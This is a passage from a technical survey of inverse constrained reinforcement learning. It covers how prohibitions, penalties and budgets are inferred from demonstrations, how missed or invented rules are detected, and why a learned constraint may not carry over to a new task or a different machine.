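A false positive is a step with no true penalty whose inferred score exceeds its true score by more than a threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the method produced almost no false positives, even with few demonstrations, and errors fell as the number of demonstrations grew. But 0.2 was the threshold that gave the fewest false positives, so the result somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. On a single grid with hard constraints and no failed actions, the method did better than Scobee and Sastry's with few demonstrations and about as well with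 many.

These measures show whether the penalties are in the right places and whether the resulting behavior resembles the demonstrations. They don't show how close the recovered penalties came to 50, which someone would need to know to predict behavior in an emergency. The grids also provide little evidence about the size of the penalties. An agent would deliberately enter a forbidden cell only if it would lose more than 50 points by going around, which would take over twelve extra straight moves and is unlikely on a grid this small. Most violations must therefore come from failed actions. The experiment is good evidence that the method tolerates accidental violations when it is given the rate at which actions fail, but weak evidence that it can learn a tradeoff.

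In their 2021 paper, Glazier and colleagues also report that the method rarely misses a true penalty. They drop this measure as misleading in their 2022 paper, because demonstrations can't reveal a forbidden cell that no sensible route passes through. Missing such a rule still matters if an agent is later sent to that cell.

Their last test was whether learned penalties transfer to a new grid. They learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the colored cells and the forbidden cells, and collected 50 new demonstrations. Over 50 repetitions, a learner that started from the old penalties earned more reward, matched the new demonstrations better and learned faster than one that started from scratch. Penalties on colors and moves still apply on the new grid, but penalties on particular cells are out of date. The comparison favors the first learner because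 it benefits from 100 demonstrations and the other sees only 50. The test shows that old penalties are a useful starting point, but not that they would keep an agent safe on a new grid without new demonstrations.

### A budget for violations

The other kind of soft constraint is a budget that holds on average, such as a limit of 3 units of energy per run. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) studies constraints of this kind.

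A budget and a penalty can produce the same behavior in one setting and different behavior in another. The table shows the average number of trips in ten on which an agent would speed if it maximized task reward under each rule and knew how common emergencies were. As before, speeding is worth 2 points on an ordinary trip and 20 in an emergency.

| Emergencies per ten trips | Ban | Penalty of 12 per violation | Budget of one violation per ten trips |
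|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Demonstrations with one emergency per ten trips are consistent with both the penalty and the budget. If emergencies stop, the agent with the budget still speeds once in ten trips to gain 2 points, because it gets no reward for leaving the budget unused. If three trips in ten are emergencies, it speeds in only one of them. Under a penalty, the agent breaks the rule whenever the gain exceeds a fixed amount, so the number of violations can vary. A budget fixes the number of violations, so the gain needed to justify one varies instead.

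Gaurav and colleagues infer the cost function for such a budget with the usual ICRL alternation. In the outer step, they adjust the cost function to maximize the cost of the policies found so far, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the budget. Occasional violations by a demonstrator are consistent with the constraint as long as the average stays within the budget.

An idealized version of this procedure provably ends with a policy that behaves exactly like the expert, if there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns the same reward as the expert. The proof uses a cost proportional to the task reward, scaled so that the expert exactly uses up the budget and any policy that earns more exceeds it. Because this constraint, "do not earn more than the expert", can explain any expert, the theorem guarantees matching behavior but not recovery of the real rule. The implemented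 version also replaces a difficult optimization with an average over past policies, so the guarantee no longer applies to it.

The experimental results for the rule itself are more encouraging. The table gives the mean squared error between the true and the learned constraint, averaged over five training runs. The environments are two grids, two versions of a cart that balances a pole, and the two simulated robots from the previous section.

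| Environment | Gaurav and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues | Imitation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Cart, move right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Cart, stay in middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Ant | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have tuned the method of Anwar and colleagues carefully enough for each environment. A more accurate constraint didn't always lead to more accurate behavior. On HalfCheetah, the policy from Anwar and colleagues' method matched the expert's movements somewhat better, though results varied a lot between runs.

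Gaurav and colleagues also made Grid A slippery, so that the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. The error in the constraint was 0.08 with no slipping, 0.02 with a 10% chance of slipping, 0.03 with 30% and 0.08 with 50%. They suggest that a little slipping helps because the agent visits more states, but that a lot of slipping makes the demonstrations too noisy.

Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget in advance, arguing that doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged. This is true if the cost can be any size, but their network's output can't exceed 1 per step. With the budget of 0.99 used in the grid and cart tests, an agent could take one step of maximum cost in 99 runs out of 100 and stay within the limit. When they raised the budget to 2.99 and 5.99, the learned constraint marked more states as costly and moved further from the true one.

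They also applied the method to about 100 recorded trajectories from German highways, where nobody knows the true constraint. The inferred gap to the car in front was 60 to 80 meters at 72 km/h and 125 to 150 meters at 144 km/h, which is three to four seconds at either speed. The other methods inferred 160 to 180 meters at the higher speed and assigned high costs to more of the situations the human drivers had been in.

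### When ordinary IRL is enough

In the inner step of ICRL, the learner has to search for the right multiplier. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this search is often unnecessary. They start from the single-task game of Kim and colleagues, in which a multiplier ν scales the cost c. Suppose that whenever c is an allowed cost function, so is every non-negative multiple of it. Then νc is already one of the candidates for c, so the search over ν adds nothing and the game becomes

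max over c, min over π of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

In the three-route example, a cost of 1 on route A with a multiplier of 2.4 has the same effect as a cost of 2.4 with no multiplier. If the cost function can represent 2.4, the multiplier is unnecessary, and the problem reduces to IRL with a reward of r − c, where r is known. A network whose output is capped at 1 can't represent that cost, so it needs the multiplier.

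Hugessen and colleagues show that a solution to the ordinary IRL problem also solves the ICRL problem under a stronger assumption, that rewards and costs are weighted sums of fixed features with weights of any sign. Costs can then be negative, which makes them bonuses. Their implementation discourages negative outputs, so the learned function mostly steers the agent away from states. Allowing costs of unlimited size also breaks a condition that Kim and colleagues need for their guarantee, but Hugessen and colleagues reply that neural networks usually fall outside such guarantees anyway.

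The experiments used five simulated robots, with five training runs of 5 million steps each. The constraints mostly limited the robots' horizontal position. Methods were compared on four summary statistics each for the share of episodes with a violation and the reward earned before the first violation. Plain IRL had significantly fewer violations than an existing version of Anwar and colleagues' method on three of the four statistics, with similar or better reward. With three changes to stabilize training, IRL was significantly better on all four reward statistics and on three of the four for violations. Most of the improvement came from one change, an extra term that pushes the cost of the states that demonstrators visit toward zero.

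The comparison is confounded because Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one behind the rival results. When they tried the rival method with their own algorithm, none of six settings worked consistently. They also report large differences between runs and don't claim that IRL is always better. Still, the experiments show that an explicit multiplier isn't needed for good results on these tasks.

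They also used demonstrations for HalfCheetah in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the constraint. Their method and the rival method both learned policies that almost never broke it, and theirs earned significantly more reward only in the 20% case. This is a success if the violations were mistakes. But if they were deliberate, as with the driver in the emergency, the policies failed to learn when to break the rule.

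Whether the shortcut loses anything depends on what the designer reuses in the next task. Hugessen and colleagues say it loses nothing, because the learned cost equals the ICRL cost up to a scaling factor, and a designer can put it into a new constrained problem and find a new multiplier there. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that keeping the constraint inside the reward as a correction term takes fewer samples than ICRL, but that the correction may fail to keep the policy safe in a new environment.

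These findings are compatible. A cost that was high enough on the original task may be too low on a new one, as with the shortcut and the detour in the first section, so an agent trained on r − c may break the rule on the new task. A designer who extracts c, sets a budget of zero and searches for a new multiplier avoids this. The saving in computation therefore applies only to inference, since the new task needs the constrained solver again. A similar concern motivates *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which treats explicit safety constraints as essential for transferring learned rewards efficiently to new tasks.

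### Choosing a prohibition, a penalty or a budget

All of these methods need a known task reward, and they differ most in how they interpret a mistake. Suppose a driver thinks speeding is never acceptable. The driver makes ten ordinary trips, on which speeding is worth 2 points, and misreads a sign on one of them.

Scobee and Sastry's method can no longer infer the ban, because one demonstration violates it. To infer a prohibition, a designer needs to know that every demonstration obeys it, or have an independent way to remove those that don't. Deleting every trip that looks like a violation doesn't work, because the designer would have to assume the rule that the method is supposed to find.

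A penalty method infers a penalty of about 4.2 from the same ten trips, so the learner will speed whenever doing so is worth 5 points. More data helps little, since one slip in a hundred trips gives a penalty of about 6.6 and one in a thousand gives about 8.9, even if the driver's true penalty for speeding is 50. Glazier and colleagues avoid this problem in their grids because their model includes the 10% chance that an action fails. A designer can do the same for an icy road if someone has measured how often cars skid, but few people know how often a driver misreads a sign. The designer also needs a task reward that reflects the reasons for breaking the rule, and demonstrations in which those reasons are sometimes strong enough and sometimes not.

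A budget treats the driver's mistake as an allowance. The learner may speed on one trip in ten, and it will choose the trips where speeding earns the most reward, although the driver's mistake had nothing to do with reward. Gaurav and colleagues suspect that their method would do something similar with imperfect demonstrators in general, finding constraints under which the imperfect behavior counts as optimal. The designer also has to choose the budget beforehand and be confident that the demonstrations contain about the same mix of situations as the agent will face.

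A budget suits a rule about a total, such as energy use over a month. A penalty better describes a rule like the speed limit, where people accept exceptions for good reasons, though the size of the penalty will often be uncertain. When even one violation is unacceptable, the designer needs a prohibition and should expect it to be too strict in emergencies. Gaurav and colleagues propose, for future work, a limit that must hold with at least a chosen probability. This would rule out a policy that meets an average limit by behaving well on most runs and very badly on a few, if the bad runs are more common than the chosen probability allows.

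## Checking an inferred constraint for missing and invented rules

When a learner infers prohibitions, penalties or budgets from demonstrations, it can miss a rule that the demonstrators followed, which leaves the agent free to break it. It can also invent a rule that no demonstrator was following, which makes the agent give up reward unnecessarily.

An agent with a missing rule may behave perfectly on the task it learned from, because the forbidden act brings no extra reward there, and then break the rule on the first task where it does. An agent with an invented rule takes needless detours or finds no permitted way to finish a task, though it too may look perfect on the original task, as the imitation baseline did in Anwar and colleagues' Ant test. Matching the demonstrators on that task rules out neither error, so a designer has to check the evidence for each rule.

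### How much evidence the demonstrations give

In the three-route example, routes A, B and C earn −2, −4 and −6, and all ten demonstrators take B. Suppose the learner has already banned A. Banning the unused route C as well makes the demonstrations 3.6 times as likely, so a method whose only test is whether the fit improves will add the ban.

The size of this improvement depends on how tempting the act is. Let p be the probability that a demonstrator would take route C if it were open. Under the exponential model, N demonstrators who all avoid it make a ban likelier by a factor of

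1 / (1 − p)^N

The table varies the reward of route C. Its last two columns start from even odds that the ban exists.

| Reward of route C | p | Factor after ten demonstrations | Probability of a ban after ten | Demonstrations needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 50% | 1,024 | 99.9% | 5 |
| −6 | 12% | 3.6 | 78% | 24 |
| −10 | 0.25% | 1.025 | 51% | about 1,190 |

If route C earns −10, banning it changes the likelihood of the demonstrations by under 3%. A learner that keeps only well-supported rules will therefore miss a real rule against such an unattractive route.

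The fourth column shows what a Bayesian method adds. It gives each candidate constraint a prior probability, multiplies that by the likelihood of the demonstrations, and keeps the resulting distribution. A probability of 51% shows the designer that the demonstrations give almost no evidence about route C, whereas a plain "no ban" looks the same as a finding that the route is open. With a prior that only one unused route in a hundred is forbidden, the 78% in the second row falls to 3.5%, and reaching 95% takes 60 demonstrations instead of 24. Treating every candidate as equally plausible at the start therefore makes invented rules more likely.

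Earlier Bayesian versions of ICRL lose some of this information because they report only the average of the distribution, as Subramanian and colleagues point out in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The average is not guaranteed to be as strict as the true constraint, and it can stay the same while the evidence grows.

Their alternative works on whole trajectories. In their example of a car changing lanes, the method estimates the fraction of people who would judge a maneuver safe. A neural network compares the maneuver with the expert's trajectories and outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a fraction. The user picks a confidence level, say 90%, and the method uses the value that the true fraction exceeds with 90% probability. For example, Beta distributions with parameters (8, 2) and (80, 20) both average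 0.8, but their values at 90% confidence are 0.63 and 0.75. More evidence therefore lets the learner relax the constraint at the same confidence level.

This also gives a test of whether there are enough demonstrations:

1. Infer a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one at the chosen confidence level.
2. Train a policy under it.
3. If the policy earns less than the designer requires, collect more demonstrations and repeat.

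With too few demonstrations, the inferred constraint is very strict and the policy loses reward. The procedure reduces the risk of missing rules but can produce invented ones, which remain until more data remove them. To recognize the lost reward, the designer needs a reasonable idea of what a policy that follows the rules can earn, and the demonstrators' own reward is an obvious benchmark. The 90% figure is only as reliable as the network that produces the two parameters.

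Choosing informative demonstrations can take far less effort than collecting many. If route B is closed for repairs, a single traveler who takes route C shows that C is allowed, whereas 1,190 travelers who choose B when it is open would only make a ban on C probable. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates this choice. Its algorithm keeps a distribution over possible constraints, samples candidates from it, and uses them to pick the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the true constraint.

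### What more demonstrations of the same task cannot settle

Several constraints may fit even unlimited demonstrations equally well. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore try to recover the feasible cost set, which contains every cost function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Among those, they keep the ones that penalize as few actions as possible.

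Their conditions compare two quantities. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the extra reward from taking action a once in state s and then following the expert's policy, compared with following that policy throughout. The excess cost D(s, a) is the same comparison for cost. A cost function belongs to the set if, for every state and action,

- D(s, a) = 0 where the expert takes the action
- D(s, a) > 0 where the expert avoids the action and A(s, a) > 0
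- D(s, a) ≤ 0 where the expert avoids the action and A(s, a) ≤ 0

Under a hard constraint the expert never incurs a cost, so D(s, a) is the cost of the action itself. Costs can't be negative, so the last condition makes that cost zero. At the fork in the three-route example, route A has an advantage of +2, so its cost must be positive, while route C has an advantage of −2, so its cost must be zero. The size of A's cost is undetermined, but with a budget of zero, any positive cost forbids the route.

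Route C has a cost of zero because the learner marks as few actions as possible as forbidden, but the demonstrations would look the same if C were actually banned. Marking so few actions protects against invented rules, but it also guarantees that the learner misses every rule against an action that would not have increased the reward.

Ties are harder to interpret. If C earned −4, the same as B, the conditions above would still assign it no cost, because an expert may pick one of two equally good routes out of habit. The exponential model instead assumes that each demonstrator chooses between equal routes at random, so ten choices of B give odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of a ban on C. The right answer depends on whether the ten people chose independently, which the trajectories don't show.

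Soft constraints add another ambiguity, because costs charged at different times can explain the same behavior. For example, a toll on entering a tunnel can have the same discounted total as a slightly larger toll on leaving it. The full formula of Yue and colleagues includes a term for these shifts in timing.

The tests used four small grids where 5% of actions were random. The learned policies approached the expert's in reward and cost, but in two of the grids the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, however long training ran. The algorithm found the forbidden cells that would have given a quicker way to the goal but missed those that made no difference to the expert, so measuring only reward and violations would not have revealed the omissions.

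Their formal standard of success has the same weakness, because it measures the estimate against the set of smallest explanations, which may not contain the real rule. Completeness requires every constraint in that set to have a close match in the estimated set, and accuracy requires every estimated constraint to have a close match in the true one. Meeting both therefore doesn't guarantee that no rules are missing or invented. The standard is also hard to meet. The number of samples in their proof grows with the number of state-action pairs and the inverse square of the permitted error, and it grows further as the smallest reward difference between the expert's action and an alternative shrinks. Each sample includes the expert's choice in whatever state the learner has reached, which a fixed set of recordings cannot provide.

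Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They take the constraint as known and ask which rewards explain the expert. If the policy gets a bonus for randomness, so that only one policy is optimal, and the constraint satisfies a mild technical condition, the swap of a budget for a penalty from the first section is exact:

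optimal policy for r under the constraint = optimal policy for r − ξΨ without it

where Ψ is the cost of each step and ξ ≥ 0 is the right price per unit of cost. The expert's behavior therefore depends on reward and cost only through the combination r − ξΨ.

Suppose a rule lets travelers use route A on at most one trip in ten, and they use it exactly that often. Under the exponential model, A's reward minus the rule's penalty is then about −6.07. The reward could be −2 with a penalty of 4.07, 10 with a penalty of 16.07, or −6.07 with a rule that doesn't affect the travelers at all. Someone who knows the rule can conclude only that the reward is at least −6.07.

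Without constraints, and with the usual bonus for randomness, an agent's behavior determines its reward except for one harmless kind of change, which adds a value when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this is generally not true with constraints. They also prove that a learned reward carries over to new dynamics and constraints in general only if it is correct up to an added constant.

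### Looking for violations inside a learned model

Demonstrators never show the forbidden behavior, so several methods let the learner try it or give the learner records of others who did. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid both in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They train a neural network on the expert's recordings to predict how the robot moves, then search for violations in the motions it predicts.

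One of the method's two sources of evidence is a set of optimality conditions from calculus. At the best permitted choice, either the constraint is not binding and no small change would raise the reward, or the demonstrator is at the constraint's boundary and only a forbidden change would raise it. The learner adjusts the constraint so that the demonstrator's steps approximately satisfy these conditions.

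The other source is a set of imagined alternatives:

1. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration.
2. Randomly change the actions to make 64 variants, and predict where each leads.
3. Add up each variant's reward, plus an estimate of what the robot could still earn from its final state.
4. Keep the variants that beat the expert's own actions, and train the constraint to assign them a high cost.

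If the expert's run is the best permitted run, a variant that actually earns more must break a rule. This proof assumes that the expert, the predictions and the estimate of later reward are all perfect. In tests on five simulated robot tasks, 92% to 100% of the selected variants contained a real violation. Violations could take time to appear. In HalfCheetah, where the robot must not go too far backward, none of the selected variants broke the rule after one step, but 83% were violating it after 24.

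Zhang and colleagues also trained the constraint on each source of evidence alone. The table gives the share of transitions in a separate dataset that each learned constraint allowed.

| Task and constrained quantity | True constraint | Optimality conditions only | Imagined alternatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
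| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The constraint inferred from the optimality conditions alone usually allowed too much. Using only the imagined alternatives produced a constraint that forbade everything, and robots trained under it earned very little reward. On three tasks they committed few violations, but only because they barely moved, so a violation count would have ranked this useless constraint first on those tasks. Combining the two sources gave the constraint closest to the true one on average, though it was too strict on every task.

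The full method also reduced violations compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from recordings that may include rule-breaking runs. Over ten training runs, violations per 1,000 steps fell from 88 to 3 on the Ant speed limit and from 170 to 74 on the Walker speed limit, with smaller or intermediate reductions on the other three. So the learned constraint can be too strict overall while the trained robot still breaks the real rule.

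In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. Robots that planned with the inferred map spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% under ICSDICE.

The method learns the constraint without unsafe data, but in the robot tests Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy on 200,000 additional transitions from a dataset that includes violations, after filtering out the transitions that the learned constraint rejected. The imagined alternatives must also earn more reward than the expert, so this method, like the others, can't detect rules against acts that don't increase reward.

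A designer who knows the form of the rule and lacks only one number may need much less data. From a single demonstration, Zhang and colleagues inferred a limit of −2.98 on HalfCheetah's position, where the true value was −3. For the Ant robot they got −2.05 instead of −3, which would forbid nearly a third of the allowed space behind its starting point.

### When the assumed task reward is wrong

Behavior depends on reward minus penalty, so a learner that assumes the wrong reward puts the error into the penalty:

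inferred penalty = true penalty + (assumed reward − true reward)

A learner can infer a rule that doesn't exist if it assumes too high a reward for an act, and miss a real rule if it assumes too low a reward. Suppose no rule forbids route A, but it has a toll that the designer forgot, so its true reward is −8 and the learner assumes −2. The learner then finds that a ban on route A would make the ten observed choices of route B about 570 million times likelier. With the correct reward, a ban would make them only 1.2 times likelier. If instead route A is banned and its true reward is −2, but the designer assumes −8, the learner calculates that the ban makes the choices only 1.2 times likelier and will probably miss it.

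A bad reward function can therefore produce an invented rule with a large likelihood ratio, and more data does not correct the error. If a hundred travelers all avoided the toll, the invented ban would look even more certain.

Zhang and colleagues showed this effect in tests that replaced the exact task reward with a neural network trained to predict it. Violations rose on all five robot tasks, to between about two and six times their previous level. On the Ant task that limits joint speeds, they went from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. A network can predict reward values well and still get wrong how reward changes with small changes in action, which the optimality conditions depend on. Training the network to match those slopes as well reduced violations on every task, but it requires the slopes of the true reward, which a designer who doesn't know the reward won't have.

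A better safeguard is to test the assumed reward where no rule applies. Scobee and Sastry did something similar when they recorded people crossing an empty floor before inferring the obstacle. If the reward predicts behavior badly in such a setting, the learner shouldn't use it to infer rules elsewhere.

### Demonstrators who differ or disagree

A single reward function is also wrong when demonstrators want different things. One driver wants to arrive early and another wants a scenic road, but both must respect the speed limit. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues address this case in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume K types of demonstrator who share the same prohibitions C, with type k making up a share qₖ of the total. The probability of a trajectory ξ that respects the prohibitions is

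P(ξ) = Σₖ qₖ × e^Rₖ(ξ) / Zₖ(C)

where Rₖ is the reward of type k and Zₖ(C) is its normalizer, as in the model from earlier sections. Nobody tells the algorithm who produced which trajectory. It estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type, updates the types' rewards accordingly, and then adds the prohibition that most improves the fit to all the data. It repeats these steps several times.

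The test environment is a small grid with grass, rocks and water. One type of demonstrator prefers grass, the other prefers rocks, and neither may enter water. From ten unlabeled trajectories of each type, the algorithm recovered the two preferences and marked the water as forbidden. When some demonstrators walk on rocks, others' avoidance of them is only weak evidence of a rule. Demonstrators with different preferences can therefore help to separate rules from preferences.

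The algorithm also marked ordinary cells that neither type had visited. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, only the stopping threshold prevents such mistakes. Shah and colleagues say that setting this threshold is arguably the most critical step. If it is too low, the algorithm marks cells that people merely disliked as forbidden, and if it is too high, the algorithm misses cells that really are forbidden.

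The highest threshold tried, 2.0, gave the fewest invented rules, but the comparison did not count missing ones. In the three-route example, the ban on route A improves the fit by 2.016 per demonstration, so a threshold of 2.0 would barely keep it. If route A earned −2.1 instead of −2, the same threshold would miss the ban.

To test how much it helps to model different types, Shah and colleagues ran the algorithm 50 times on pooled data from both types, with either two types or one in the model.

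| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marked cells that were truly forbidden | 86% | 87% |
| Share of forbidden cells found | 94% | 96% |
| Share of allowed cells wrongly marked | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Mean squared error of the constraint | 0.027 | 0.023 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In a separate comparison, the algorithm's error was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Since the one-type version did about as well, most of that advantage probably doesn't come from modeling different types. It may come from learning the rewards instead of assuming them. The experiment used one simple kind of environment, and the designer had to supply the number of types.

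The algorithm assumes that all demonstrators follow the same rules. It drops a prohibition if even one demonstrator violates it, while penalty methods average across demonstrators. If five of ten drivers always speed and five never do, and speeding is worth 2 points, the fitted penalty is 2. An agent with that penalty is indifferent to speeding, unlike any of the ten drivers. The designer has to decide whose standard the agent should follow, because more demonstrations won't settle it.

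Demonstrators' mistakes can lead us to infer a rule that doesn't exist, as well as miss one that does. If none of the ten travelers knew that route A existed, their choices would look the same as if they were obeying a ban on it. If they all relied on the same outdated map, their choices would not be ten independent pieces of evidence, even though the likelihood formula treats them that way.

### Rules that the features cannot express

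All of the step-by-step methods assign a cost to a state and an action, or to features of them. They cannot represent a rule that depends on anything else, and they can infer a rule that doesn't exist to explain the missing rule's effects.

A hard-constraint method can't correctly infer a rule that comes from a promise if the state doesn't record that the promise was made. Suppose a courier promised a neighbor not to use a shared driveway this week. The method infers a permanent ban if the demonstrations come only from this week, and no ban if they include other weeks when the courier used it.

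Cumulative limits have a similar problem. If truck drivers must stop after nine hours, no stretch of road is forbidden in itself. A learner that sees drivers stop at the same motel might infer that the road beyond it is off limits. Drivers who started closer to the motel would drive past it, which would disprove the ban and leave the learner with no rule. Adding the hours driven to the state solves the problem, but only if the designer thinks to do it. A budget doesn't help, because it limits only the average.

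A rule with an exception depends on a combination of features. Suppose stopping on the shoulder of a highway carries a penalty of 10 unless the car has broken down. If the penalty is a weighted sum of "on the shoulder" and "broken down", the second weight must be −10 to cancel the first. The sum then gives a bonus of 10 to a car that breaks down in a traffic lane. A combined feature, "on the shoulder and not broken down", expresses the rule correctly. A neural network can learn such combinations if its input includes whether the car has broken down.

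A duty to act is harder to recover than a ban because the learner infers rules only from the higher-scoring alternatives that people gave up. Suppose a driver who passes an accident can drive on for 0 points, stop and help for −5, or stop and film for −6. When the demonstrators all help, the learner infers a ban on driving on, since that is the only alternative that scores higher than helping. On a task where filming scores −4 and helping still scores −5, the agent stops and films instead of helping.

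Liu and colleagues describe a more flexible form, in which a cost applies to a whole trajectory and need not be a sum over its steps. A model that reads the full sequence could in principle represent promises and totals. It would still need demonstrations that distinguish a promise from a permanent ban, and there are far more possible rules over whole histories than over single steps. If people in the same recorded state, with the same reward, consistently make different choices on different occasions, the state may be missing something that matters to them, and this warning sign is easy to check for.

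### A short checklist

- For each inferred ban, estimate how often an unrestricted agent would have done the forbidden thing. If the answer is rarely, treat the ban as unproven, however well it fits.
- For each harmful act that the constraint permits, ask whether any demonstrator had a reason to do it. If nobody did, request a demonstration in which the act would pay, or write the rule by hand.
- Change the assumed reward within its plausible range and infer the constraint again. Flag rules that appear or disappear.
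- Leave out one demonstrator or group at a time, and find out whether the rest learned the task from the same source.
- Report the share of real rules found and the share of inferred rules that are real, wherever someone knows the true constraint. Reward and violation counts can hide both errors.
- List the promises, totals, exceptions and duties that apply to the task, and check that the state contains what each one depends on.

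## Reusing an inferred constraint on a new task or a different machine

Suppose a learner watches recordings of a car that never hits anything. The car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so its stopping distance, v²/(2b) for speed v and braking b, is 25 m. The recordings never show the car doing 20 m/s with an obstacle less than 25 m ahead, so the learner infers that such states are forbidden. A designer then gives the same rule to a car that brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 m to stop. At 20 m/s and 26 m from an obstacle, the second car still obeys the rule but is too close to stop before hitting it.

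The demonstrator's rule was "don't hit the obstacle", but the constraint the learner inferred also depends on the first car's brakes. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, in general, learning from safe demonstrations produces a backward reachable tube. The failure set contains the states in which the constraint has already been violated, and the tube also contains every state from which a violation can no longer be avoided. For the first car, the failure set is contact with the obstacle, and the tube adds every combination of speed v and distance d with d < v²/16.

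### Why safe demonstrations reveal the point of no return

Suppose two experts drive the same machine and maximize the same objective, but one avoids only the failure set and the other avoids the whole tube. Qadri and colleagues' lemma is that both have the same best policies. The tube contains the failure set, so the second expert avoids failure too. The first expert must also stay out of the tube, because failure is certain once it enters. Both experts therefore choose from the same policies, so no number of safe demonstrations on that machine can reveal which set an expert avoids.

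The lemma assumes that entering the tube always ends in failure, but most real data is less clear-cut. A recording that stops one second before the impact shows a state from the tube but no failure. Qadri and colleagues also define the tube for the worst possible disturbance, such as the strongest gust of wind, so an expert who meets only light wind could pass through some of those states unharmed.

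Their theorem goes further and says that one idealized round of ICRL recovers the tube exactly:

1. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy on the task reward plus the usual bonus for randomness. Because of the bonus, this policy has some chance of reaching every state.
2. The expert maximizes the same objective but avoids the failure set. It has some chance of reaching every state outside the tube and no chance of reaching any state inside it.
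3. The learner trains a classifier to separate its own states from the expert's. The best possible classifier is ĉ(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s)), where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) are how often the learner and the expert visit state s.
4. Inside the tube, ρ_E(s) is zero and ĉ(s) is infinite. Everywhere else ĉ(s) is finite, so the states with an infinite value are exactly the tube.

The theorem assumes a perfect solver, exact visit frequencies, a classifier that can take any form, and an expert who occasionally visits every safe state. Real demonstrators violate the last assumption. The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that demonstrations provide little information about acts nobody wants to do, because its expert would eventually try every permitted act, however unattractive. If an expert enters some safe state in one run out of a thousand, there is an 82% chance that 200 recordings never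 show it, and a classifier trained on recordings that miss it will tend to mark it as forbidden.

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car-like robot that has to reach a goal without entering a circle of radius 1. Its state is its position and heading. An agile version can adjust its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5, while a clumsy version has limits of 0.7 for both. Each robot drifts forward at 0.6, and a disturbance can push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. Without the disturbance, the agile robot can reverse at 0.9 and the clumsy one at 0.1. If the clumsy robot faces the circle and the disturbance pushes it forward, it can't back away, so it has to turn early enough to avoid the circle.

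For each version, Qadri and colleagues trained experts, who knew where the circle was, on about 200 pairs of start and goal. They then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task game for five rounds and compared the result with the tube from a numerical solver. The clumsy robot had the larger tube, and the learned constraints resembled the two tubes. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage, since every extra task requires training another policy. They plot accuracy, precision and recall over three training runs but don't list the values. According to the caption, these scores compare the learned set with the circle, not the tube. The evidence that the learned constraints match the tubes is therefore mostly that the maps look similar, and it comes from one simple robot.

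They also explain why earlier work didn't run into this. Many test robots can stop or turn away almost at once, so their tube is nearly the same as the failure set. Liu and colleagues state that learned constraints generalize well across environments, which is reasonable for such robots but not for a loaded truck.

### Moving the rule to another machine

The table shows what happens if the car with weak brakes starts braking only where the car with strong brakes would have to.

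| Speed | Stopping distance at 8 m/s² | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Weak car's speed when it hits the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m | 13 m | 7 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m | 14 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 113 m | 21 m/s |

This crash happens when a designer uses the learned rule as a step-by-step check, letting the car drive normally until its next state would be forbidden. An agent that hands control to a cautious policy too late can fail in the same way, as a later section discusses. The crash doesn't happen if the designer trains a new policy for the weak car and requires the rule to hold at every moment. In training, a car that starts braking at 49 m would still enter a forbidden state just before stopping, so the policy would learn to brake at 50 m.

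Qadri and colleagues analyze this second use, with retraining. As long as some policy can satisfy the borrowed rule, the retrained policy is safe in both directions, because every machine's tube contains the failure set. The direction affects how much the machine gives up. With the weak car's rule, the strong car must stay 50 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, twice the distance it needs. If it starts 40 m away at that speed, no policy can satisfy the rule, even though the car could stop with 15 m to spare.

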